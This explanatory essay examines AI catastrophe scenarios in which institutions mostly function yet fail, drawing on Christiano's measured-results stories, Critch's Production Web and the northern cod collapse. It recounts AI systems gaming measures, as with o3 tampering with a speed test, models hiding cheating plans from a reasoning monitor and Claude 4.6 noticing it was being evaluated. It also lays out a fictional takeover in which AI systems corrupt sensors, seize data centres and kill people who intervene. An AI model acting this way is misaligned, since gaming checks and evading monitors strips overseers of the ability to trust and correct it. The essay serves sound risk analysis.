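# AI catastrophe scenarios in which institutions mostly work yet still fail

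## What these scenarios claim, and what counts as a working institution

Researchers have described many ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of these accounts depend on somebody behaving badly, such as a laboratory that hides an accident, a government that ignores a danger, or a terrorist who gets hold of a dangerous system. In others, people lose control of their societies even though regulators, auditors and the press do their jobs. The failure in these accounts is slow, and much of the trouble is visible while it builds. They also differ in this way from stories of sudden failure, in which an error or a hostile AI inside one organisation stays hidden until nobody can stop it.

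Take an imaginary country that lets AI systems run its lending, its factories and much of its public administration. Early on, the lending systems approve fraudulent loans. The financial regulator notices, fines the banks and makes them retrain the systems with heavy penalties for any loan that later proves fraudulent. When factory systems inflate their output figures, the government sends in auditors and installs sensors. Each repair works, in the sense that the reports of trouble stop. Over twenty years, though, the economy grows too complicated for any official to follow, and the auditors come to rely on AI systems of their own, which their makers have trained to keep reported trouble low. Then ministers want to change course on something large and find that they can't. They have no independent picture of what the factories make, and no staff who could run the country without the machines.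 Nobody took a bribe or hid a file. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has written stories with roughly this outline.)

Many AI researchers think an AI catastrophe is possible. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 published AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 16%. These estimates cover every route to disaster, so they do not specifically support the slow one.

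### Threat models, catastrophes and proxies

The story of the imaginary country is a rough threat model, meaning a specified chain of events by which AI could cause catastrophe, not a forecast. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to prove that any of them will happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the term more narrowly, as a search for an AI model's vulnerabilities and the harm they could lead to. The imaginary country's vulnerability is less in any one model than in the arrangements around all of them.

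Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of human control that nobody can reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and points out that people could lose all real influence over the future while remaining numerous and prosperous. It also requires separate evidence that the outcome would be permanent, beyond evidence of severe harm or long disruption. By that standard, the story above is incomplete, because ministers who cannot change course this year might train new staff and do so in ten years. A complete threat model would have to explain why they could not.

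A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. The regulator cared about fraud but measured reported fraud, which for a while rose and fell with actual fraud.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", as Christiano put it on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive, not skill, so an assistant that misreads an instruction in good faith still counts as aligned. The auditors' systems in the example probably don't meet the definition, because they aim for quiet reports and the auditors wanted honest ones. But some slow scenarios can happen even if every system faithfully serves its operator, because the operators are in conflict with one another.

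Finally, a warning shot is a visible, limited failure that could prompt action before a larger one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions the common hope that a "Chernobyl moment" would lead to global cooperation on AI, but doubts that such an event would slow a race by itself. Some writers count only events that do reduce later risk, which makes it true by definition that warning shots help. Under the looser definition, a society can have a warning shot and fail to act on it.

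### Misuse, accident and structure

By the late 2010s, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when a criminal automates fraudulent emails. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division tends to look only at the last step in the causal chain, and so steers policy towards measures aimed at that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. They proposed also considering structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or error.

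Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the role of railways in the origins of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, the trains worked as their engineers intended and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI that tracks missiles and submarines more closely could make governments doubt that ability. Even a defensively minded government might then escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

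The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ in what change would have averted the harm. Misuse could have been averted if the malicious user had had other motives or less access, and an accident if the careless engineer had been more patient or more competent. Changing any one agent does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

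Later work keeps the idea but classifies it in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it means to prevent severe harm, divides accidents into misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm unknowingly. The paper treats structural risks as a separate area and leaves them out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. That is reasonable, but it leaves the scenarios discussed here for others to address. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) repeats the 2019 complaint that the usual split neglects structural risks. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discuss loss of control under malfunctions. However, their glossary also has an entry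 for "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and this describes the imaginary country better than any malfunction does.

These boundaries are not very firm, according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. Its example, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash therefore had structural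 causes, but it also resulted from a choice by people who had reason to know better. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah (the first author of the DeepMind paper) said that "structural" sounds to him as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, which hardly fits the Uber crash.

The case shows that whether people were under structural pressure is a separate question from whether their institutions worked. Pressure can make people switch off a safeguard, but it can also act on people who leave every safeguard on and follow every rule. Only the second situation would show that institutions can mostly work and still fail.

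### A test in four steps

We can test whether any institution responsible for a hazard works by asking four questions about it. This is more exact than relying on an impression of competence, which is too vague to settle the matter.

1. Does it detect the problem?
2. Does it judge the problem correctly?
3. Does it decide in time?
4. Does it enforce the decision?

A mostly working institution performs each step about as well as its designers intended. A food inspectorate still counts as working if it misses a few bad shipments a year, as long as that is the rate expected from the sampling its legislature paid for. The financial regulator in the imaginary country also counts, because it found the bad loans, understood them, acted before the damage spread and made the banks comply.

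It is sometimes hard to tell whether an institution that deals with AI counts as working, because nobody has measured its performance. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier work that had used real incidents to test whether the criteria for escalating an AI incident catch what they are supposed to. European rules for the digital systems of financial firms are further along. They set numerical thresholds and count incidents together when they share a root cause. Without such grouping, a reporting system could perform as designed and still miss a harm spread across small incidents.

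Corruption, concealment and capture fall outside these scenarios because in each of them someone deliberately breaks a step. A bribed inspector undermines judgement, and a company that buries its own test results prevents detection. In regulatory capture, an idea that goes back to the economist George Stigler, an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, which can undermine any of the steps. These failures are common, but the familiar remedy, in principle, is to put honest and independent people in charge. A scenario of slow institutional failure adds something only if the institution would still fail with such people running it.

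Some real cases are harder to classify. *GPS-Bench* uses the phrase "visibility without authority" for a pattern that it links to capture and delegated oversight. Its examples include the delegated safety oversight of Boeing and rules that require AI developers to report without giving anyone the power to pause their work. Suppose an agency reads such reports carefully but has no power to act on them. If legislators withheld that power because they thought reporting would be enough, the agency is working as designed and the design is at fault. If companies lobbied the power away to escape it, that is capture. The agency's daily work would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the history of the law.

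### Meeting a standard that no longer fits

An institution can meet its standards and still fail, because its designers set those standards with a particular hazard in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, uses the engineering distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). The agenda applies this distinction to AI systems, but it is also useful for institutions. A failure of performance occurs when an institution does not do what its design requires. A failure of purpose occurs when it follows its design but the design no longer protects people from the hazard.

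The simplest example is timing. If a ministry's procedures allow four years to write a rule, and the hazard becomes irreversible after two, a ministry that takes the full four years will finish on schedule but too late to prevent the harm.

Testing AI models before release is a current example at the detection step. These tests rely on a model behaving under test much as it will in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned so often that it might be under evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. If a law had required only that a competent assessor run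 the standard tests and find nothing alarming, a developer might have fully complied with results that meant little. The episode also counts against the pessimist's view, because Apollo noticed and reported the problem and Anthropic published the finding. Evaluators who question their own tests can sometimes catch a failure of purpose before it does harm.

A sceptic may answer that keeping standards up to date is part of an institution's job, so a body with an obsolete standard isn't working and the paradox is a play on words. This is partly right, since an agency that neglects a review required by law has failed to perform in the ordinary sense. But a review is itself a procedure, with its own timetable and threshold of evidence, and an agency can carry one out conscientiously every five years and still have outdated rules. It also faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma":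 acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The dispute is therefore about whether AI in fact changes the hazard faster than honest review can follow. If it doesn't, the sceptic is right about most of these scenarios.

The sceptic is also right that the distinction can be abused, since after any disaster people can excuse the officials by blaming the design. To guard against this, the standard for judging whether an institution worked should come from the statutes, rules and stated aims that existed before the failure, not from what people later say the institution was for.

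### Four processes

Four processes could lead to catastrophe even when institutions mostly work. People who can no longer follow what AI systems do may judge them by measured results, which trains the systems to produce good measurements by any means that work. Competition may push firms and states into risks that each would rather avoid, because whoever slows down alone falls behind. Institutions may stop serving people once AI replaces the workers, taxpayers and soldiers they used to depend on, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Harms that a society could tolerate one at a time, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth, may interact and, as Bales argues, do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.

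## How oversight by measured results can fail

People who can't judge work directly usually judge it by its results. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still ask how many of a surgeon's patients survived. This works as long as the results people can see are a reliable guide to the results they care about. Paul Christiano worries that AI will make them unreliable, and that competent institutions won't be enough to prevent this. He made the case as a general argument in 2019 and as a story in 2021.

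### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping him decide, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand what would make Alice a good choice. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

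Organisations pursued easily measured goals long before AI, and Tobias Baumann asked in a comment on the post why AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and repeating what succeeds, or of predicting what will succeed and doing that. Both methods need a measure of success. He granted that this describes current techniques and that advanced AI need not be limited in this way. The argument therefore applies only if AI improves faster at hitting measurable targets than at pursuing vaguer ones.

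If it does, Christiano expects people to cope for a while. They notice when a proxy has gone wrong, replace it with a better one and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy gets more complicated, choosing good proxies becomes too hard for unaided people, so they give that job to AI systems too, and those systems need their own measure of success. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Many would have a vague sense of it and push for reforms that don't address the problem. Experts would argue in good faith about whether things were bad at all, since most people would be getting richer. Zvi Mowshowitz, another commenter, wondered whether this was a prediction or a description of the present.

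### A competent society that loses control anyway

Christiano's 2021 story follows one society through this process. Society handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it isn't his forecast. In the discussion of the 2019 post, he had said that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story is useful because it shows how a society could fail without stupidity or corruption being the main reason.

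The scenario begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, design new ones, pick investments and advise the military on what to buy. Before long, nobody can explain why one factory design is better than another, so people stop examining the work and judge it by its results. They can see that a company pays its shareholders, that customers like its products and that American cities survive in simulated wars. This approach is understandable, because people care about these outcomes and nobody has a better test.

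Frauds much like those in the imaginary country then occur, and the institutions respond just as well. Regulators shut down a Ponzi scheme that an AI financial adviser had chosen for its client, and developers penalise any fraud that comes to light later. In a war game, drones defending a city let the enemy take it, and they corrupt the communications to make everything there seem fine. Commanders then start checking the city by satellite. These repairs make the systems more honest in practice. But the penalties can only apply to frauds that somebody eventually discovers, so the systems learn to avoid what people will later recognise as fraud. As long as people can discover most fraud, that is nearly the same as learning to be honest.

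The society then builds on its success. It audits the auditors and installs so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. When criminals begin to use untraceable drones, governments write rules that make attacks traceable, and the attacks stop. States sign treaties against the worst abuses. A safety engineer would recommend all of this, and by every available measure it works, because people can tell that nobody is dying. But they don't understand how the rules work. AI systems maintain the surveillance and the bookkeeping, and academics study the result much as biologists study an organism they have little hope of understanding fully.

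Up to this point the institutions pass all four steps of the test, but then they start to fail at the second, judgement. In the early years, human and automated watchdogs could explain why a small anomaly might lead to something serious, and governments acted on the explanation. Later the explanations become too complicated to check. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem. Auditors trained to be more suspicious always report a hidden danger, but can't demonstrate it in a way people can follow. Their warnings are useless as evidence, because they would report a danger whether or not there was one. Inspectors still take factories apart, but they find huge numbers of machines whose purpose they can't work out.

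At the end of the story, the reporting system fails. AI systems insert flaws into some sensors, destroy others faster than anyone can notice, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with permanent good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The systems could do all this without hating humanity, because developers trained them to make sure no trouble ever shows up in the reports. They can achieve that either by keeping the world in order or by controlling the reports. Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2019 post, quoted an older text by Christiano which points out that controlling the reports is much less constrained, since a camera feed can show almost anything, including things that can't happen in the real world.

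Christiano guesses that going from a somewhat strange world to one that AI has transformed beyond recognition could take 3 to 30 years, or possibly less or more. The story assumes about three, which felt a bit fast to him. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Speed is therefore one of the main assumptions, and the word "slow" needs qualifying. When Shulman pressed him, Christiano agreed that the 2019 scenario would end in a military takeover by machines, perhaps about a year after humans lost the ability to steer. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last time anyone could have done something.

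The ending also gives a reason why the loss would be permanent, which the example of the imaginary country did not. Christiano later clarified that he sees the catastrophic versions of this scenario as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main thing that would make the problem permanent. Bad measurement explains how people lose track of what is happening, but explaining why they can't recover also requires AI systems that take control and keep it.

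### The northern cod

No society has yet handed its economy to AI, so a historical test has to come from elsewhere. The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is useful because a large government department managed it by numbers for fifteen years and then had to close it. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most spectacular case of industrial trawling causing a stock to crash under "a seemingly sophisticated management regime".

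The northern cod fishery had already collapsed once. Foreign trawlers drove the catch up to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had fallen to around 139,000. In 1977 Canada claimed control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, cut the foreign share and set out to rebuild the stock. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, describes the core strategy from 1984, which was to take about 16% of the catchable fish each year. As the stock appeared to recover, the Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in the mid-1980s.

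Nobody can count fish in the open sea, so the scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from the commercial catch rate, meaning how much fish the boats caught for a given amount of effort. If trawlers catch half as much per hour as they used to, there are probably about half as many fish. But the catch rate can stay high while the stock shrinks, for two reasons. Crews buy better engines, nets and fish-finding equipment, so they catch more per hour from the same number of fish. Cod also gather in dense groups, which skippers look for, so boats can fill their nets as long as some groups remain, even as cod disappear elsewhere.

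A made-up example shows how strongly the two effects can combine. Suppose the stock falls by 84% over 15 years, to 0.16 of its original size, while gear becomes 5% more efficient every year. Suppose also that the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock, because boats go wherever the fish are still dense. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, so with unchanged gear the catch rate would fall by 60%. But after 15 years the gear is 1.05^15, or about 2.08, times as efficient, so the catch rate ends at 0.4 × 2.08 = 0.83 of its original level, a drop of only 17%. The stock shrinks by more than 11% a year, while the catch rate falls by just over 1% a year, a decline that a few good seasons could easily hide. With only one of the two effects, the catch rate would have fallen by at least 60%, which somebody could have noticed.

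The government scientists Baird, Bishop and Murphy reported in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991) that the commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. By their later estimates, the stock grew over roughly the same period to about two and a half times its mid-1970s low, then began to shrink after 1984. The catch rate therefore exaggerated a real recovery for several years, and it fell only slightly at first when the stock declined.

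*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that between 1981 and 1992 the share of research survey hauls with very little cod rose from 76% to 97%, while hauls of medium density almost vanished. The densest hauls stayed at around 1.5% until 1992 and then disappeared. A trawler captain who was good at finding the remaining dense groups would have had little reason to worry until then.

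### Did the fisheries institutions work?

DFO had better information than the catch rate alone, because it also ran research-vessel surveys, which always indicated a smaller stock. The assessors usually chose a stock size midway between the two, though Baird and colleagues admit that nothing justified giving either source more weight than the other. Then the 1986 survey found an unusually large number of fish. Abnormally cold water was a plausible reason to distrust the low surveys of the two previous years, and the 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. Three years later, the scientists estimated that the 1986 stock had been about 60% of the size implied by the 1987 assessment.

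Small-boat fishermen near the coast also reported that they were catching less. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* found that the catch rates they reported fell by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets over the 12 years before the closure, even though they were fishing harder. An independent panel led by Leslie Harris reviewed the case for the government. Its report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris 1990), concluded that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals". The panel thought the scientists might have treated the fishermen's scepticism as a warning if they had been less strongly committed to the belief that the strategy was working. This resembles the fourth stage of Christiano's story, with the important difference that the fishermen's evidence was easy to understand.

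In the years up to 1988, detection and judgement failed mostly through honest error. The scientists followed their methods, but the methods gave the wrong answer. Boats killed fish at more than twice the intended rate for over a decade, which could happen without anyone hiding anything. The panel blamed weak scientific management and peer review, but its report also stresses how hard it is to count fish over such a vast area with short and unreliable data series.

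In autumn 1988 the scientists found the error themselves, using two more years of data and a more objective method of calculation. Early in 1989 they confirmed it and calculated that the agreed strategy now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The minister set the quota at 235,000, according to Emery, to minimise job losses and keep the stock close to its present size. When the Harris panel asked in 1990 for an immediate further cut, the minister refused because of the hardship it would cause that year. The quota fell to about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991, and Canada closed the fishery in July 1992. By then 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes of spawning fish were left, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier.

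The third step, a timely decision, therefore failed after the first two had begun to work. It is less clear whether the minister broke the rules. In 1982 a federal task force had ranked the industry's viability first and employment second among the aims of fisheries policy, so a minister who protected jobs was following stated priorities. Enforcement was also patchy. European fleets fished just outside the 200-mile line despite an international moratorium there, and unreported catches by inshore boats may have tripled by the end of the 1980s.

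Not everyone accepts that the catch rate was to blame. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (Shelton 2005) re-estimated the historical stock using only the research surveys. It found that the catch-rate data had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and population was a significant factor in the collapse. In 1992 the government mainly blamed ecological causes such as cold water. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings 2022) rejects that explanation and blames overfishing. The square-root example shows how a measure can mislead people, but it shouldn't be taken as a full account of the collapse.

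The cod case supports about half of Christiano's argument. It shows that honest and qualified people can rely on a faulty measure for ten years while receiving sincere warnings. It doesn't show that institutions stay unaware of such mistakes, because an independent source of data eventually exposed this one. People then knew roughly what the numbers meant but put off acting on them, which is an ordinary political failure. The AI case is worse because, unlike cod, an AI system whose developers reward it for good reports adapts to the way people check on it.

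The damage lasted much longer than the government predicted. The minister's announcement included a graph projecting that the spawning stock would grow about tenfold by 1994. Hutchings recounts that scientists had criticised the projection at a meeting in Ottawa, but learned there that it was too late to change because the graph was already in the minister's briefing papers. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people lost their jobs, and the stock had still not recovered by 2022. People still disagree about whether it is growing. After the government raised the quota from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes in 2025, The Independent's *Politicizing science* objected that the stock had not grown since 2015–16, while one of the experts in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* read the same assessments as showing steady growth since 2010.

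### What current AI systems do

AI systems already satisfy measures in ways that defeat the measures' purpose. A commenter on *What failure looks like* mentions an old example in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. It collected as many bonus items as it could and never finished the race. This was a toy problem, and the program's designers could see what was wrong by watching the screen.

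In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that leading models, which people already use for real work, were cheating on its programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the way the test measured speed. METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no, so it could tell that a better measurement was not the purpose of the task but pursued one anyway.

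A few months earlier, OpenAI researchers had tried something close to the second stage of Christiano's story. During training, they penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model stopped writing down its intention to cheat, so the monitor found fewer such plans, but the model still cheated at a significant rate.

Together with Apollo Research's inconclusive tests of Claude 4.6, these cases are evidence for the early part of the story. They show that current systems can do well on a measure without serving its purpose, and that penalties can teach them to hide what they are doing. In each case, though, people noticed the problem by reading the code or the reasoning, or at least saw that their test was no longer informative. None of these cases shows that AI systems could corrupt a whole network of independent checks, as they do at the end of the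 story.

### Would partly aligned AI repair the problem?

In his comments on the 2019 post, Shulman raised a different objection, that a half-controlled world where everything looks fine but nobody is really in charge wouldn't last. If people have AI that is fairly well aligned, he expects them to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, including the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If they have already lost the power to reverse the damage, he thinks they will keep losing control over the future until they have almost none.

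The commenter SoerenMind replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. A system that has learned to produce convincing work will produce convincing alignment research, whether or not it is correct. People could guard against this if they could easily check the proposed solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. SoerenMind thought it plausible, but a big assumption, that each generation of systems could help people supervise a slightly more capable one.

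Christiano partly agreed with Shulman. He thinks that avoiding the most blatant failures, such as AI systems tampering with sensors, is far easier than solving the whole problem, because most ways of tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise as suspicious. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah expected people to solve the measurement problem by default, since they would use AI to improve their own reasoning. In the 2021 story, people do a huge amount of work on alignment with powerful AI assistants, but the problem proves too hard anyway.

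The objection is strongest where people can check a repair more easily than they could have made it, which is true of computer code with good tests but mostly not of advice on how to run a country. Repairing the measure may also not be enough. In the cod fishery, scientists repaired it within months, but the government took three more years to stop the fishing. Even if Shulman is right, his argument mainly shortens the middle period, and one of the two ways he gives for that period to end is the catastrophe.

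### What economists know about agents

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A principal, such as a company's owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and wants different things. The owner gets less than a perfectly loyal manager would deliver, and the manager may earn something extra, which economists call an agency rent. The comparison with AI is now common. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals as an example of this problem. It argues that mechanism design, the study of how to set up rules and incentives, already has names for much of what AI researchers call scheming.

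In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this research to argue against Christiano. He finds it plausible that losses to disloyal agents grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so if AI made people twice as productive, they might lose twice as much and still come out ahead. He reads Christiano as claiming that losses will grow so much faster than gains that everyone ends up ruined, and he knows of nothing in the literature that supports this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as an agent can be, yet they typically find modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ministers than with clever ones.

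Carlier and Davidson (2020) put the objection to Christiano and report his answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* He doesn't think his scenario needs unusually large agency rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents year after year until they had more influence over the future than people did. The great loss would come later, when they used that influence, and principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with the rents they collect. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature neither contradicts the scenario nor gives it much support.

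They also doubt that the existing models fit AI. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results depend heavily on the details of each model, so findings about managers and owners may not carry over to AI. They weakened their claim that AI agents *will* get some rents, saying only that AI agents *could*, after a reader asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all if agents compete for the work. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among AI agents might be fierce and their rents small.

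Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too* identifies another weak point in Hanson's argument. Agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and the losses stay modest in most models because somebody enforces the contract. Carlier and Davidson respond that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly notice and stop using them. That is a good answer for an ordinary market, but it is less convincing in Christiano's story, where all the signs people could notice suggest that the contracts are working.

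Hanson is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict ruin, and economics doesn't meet it for them. A comment under his essay describes a small 2023 experiment in which Phelps and Ranson found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The result shows a conflict of interest but gives little evidence of how large the losses could become. A better test would have a weaker principal supervise a stronger agent through reports that the agent can influence, and measure whether the losses level off as the gap in ability widens. The young monarch in Hanson's essay is not quite in that position, because a minister who robs the crown has to reckon with judges, generals and rival ministers who are about as clever as he is and can read the accounts themselves.

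## How competition can defeat each actor's caution

In Christiano's stories, things go wrong when people can no longer tell what their AI systems are doing. Competition could lead to a similar outcome even when people understand quite well what their systems are doing, because no firm or government wants to be the only one to slow down.

### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route and the rest follow,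 but different people may be in front at different times. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping just one friend away.

Critch thinks a process like this is probably robust because some control loop keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. In an economy, competitive pressure can act as the control loop. Firms that produce faster and more cheaply grow, and slower firms copy them or shrink. If a cautious manager takes over one firm, that firm loses orders until the owners replace the manager or the firm closes. Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and it probably would, because such a process is easy to disturb at any one point but recovers.

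Some of these processes protect people. Critch supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find good ways of regulating AI. Such competition could keep pace with the technology when a single ministry might not.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web, which he tells in several versions. In the first, technology companies sell software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that use it close deals faster, and companies that don't fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and soon these firms can run without any input from outside. One of them develops software that also does engineers' work, including upgrades to the management software.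 Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

For a while people are better off, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend too much on what they produce. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

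Version 1c adds better auditing, which might seem enough to save these people. Some banks automate to keep up, so the companies don't need to leave the banking system. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. These governments have noticed a problem, judged it serious and acted on it, which is most of what the four-step test requires.

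Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their output and exports boom. Countries with stricter rules have to relax them or become less important. A minister can relax the rules without being corrupt or foolish, because if the factories can move abroad, strict rules at home cost citizens income and do little to reduce the danger. Later, some people ask their governments to shut the whole system down. The governments don't, because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is a failure of purpose, because each regulator has power only within its own country, while the competition is international.

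In version 1b, software replaces engineers before managers. In 1a, the companies abandon the banks, while in 1c some banks automate. Every version ends the same way because faster ways of doing a task replace slower ones, which usually depend on people. Critch makes a similar point with two stories about war, in which two countries deter each other by threatening annihilation. In one, machines retaliate automatically after a false alarm. In the other, humans make the decision, but the same false alarm leads to the same outcome because officials follow public instructions to retaliate.

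Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. One reader, who makes every researcher he mentors study the post, still objects that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation, so the control loop may be weaker, or at least slower, than the stories require.

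### Why antitrust law would find no harm

Critch doubts that antitrust law, which exists to stop firms from suppressing competition, would protect people from such powerful companies. American courts mostly judge a firm's conduct by its effect on consumer welfare: roughly, whether buyers face higher prices, less choice or worse products. In the Production Web, prices are very low and goods are plentiful, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a customer harmed in these ways. People are losing control over their economy, but prices don't reflect that loss.

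Critch goes further and suggests that it would be difficult or impossible to prove liability or harm through the legal system at all. That seems too strong, since a company that poisons drinking water can break environmental law even if its products are cheap. But environmental law would apply mainly to the last stage of the story, when nobody can enforce it any more.

### A payoff example

An example with invented numbers shows how two careful firms can reach an outcome neither wants. Firms A and B each decide whether to keep human review of their AI systems' decisions or to automate further. If both keep review, each earns 6. A firm that automates takes 3 from its rival, though these gains cancel out if both automate. Each firm that automates also adds to a shared danger, which lowers each firm's earnings by 2.

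| | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **A automates** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps review, A earns 7 by automating and 6 by keeping review. If B automates, A earns 2 by automating and 1 by keeping review. So A does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and earn 2 each, although they would both prefer the 6 each they would earn if both kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms understand the danger and fully account for their own share of it. If A appoints more cautious directors who accept earning 1, B still automates and the danger remains.

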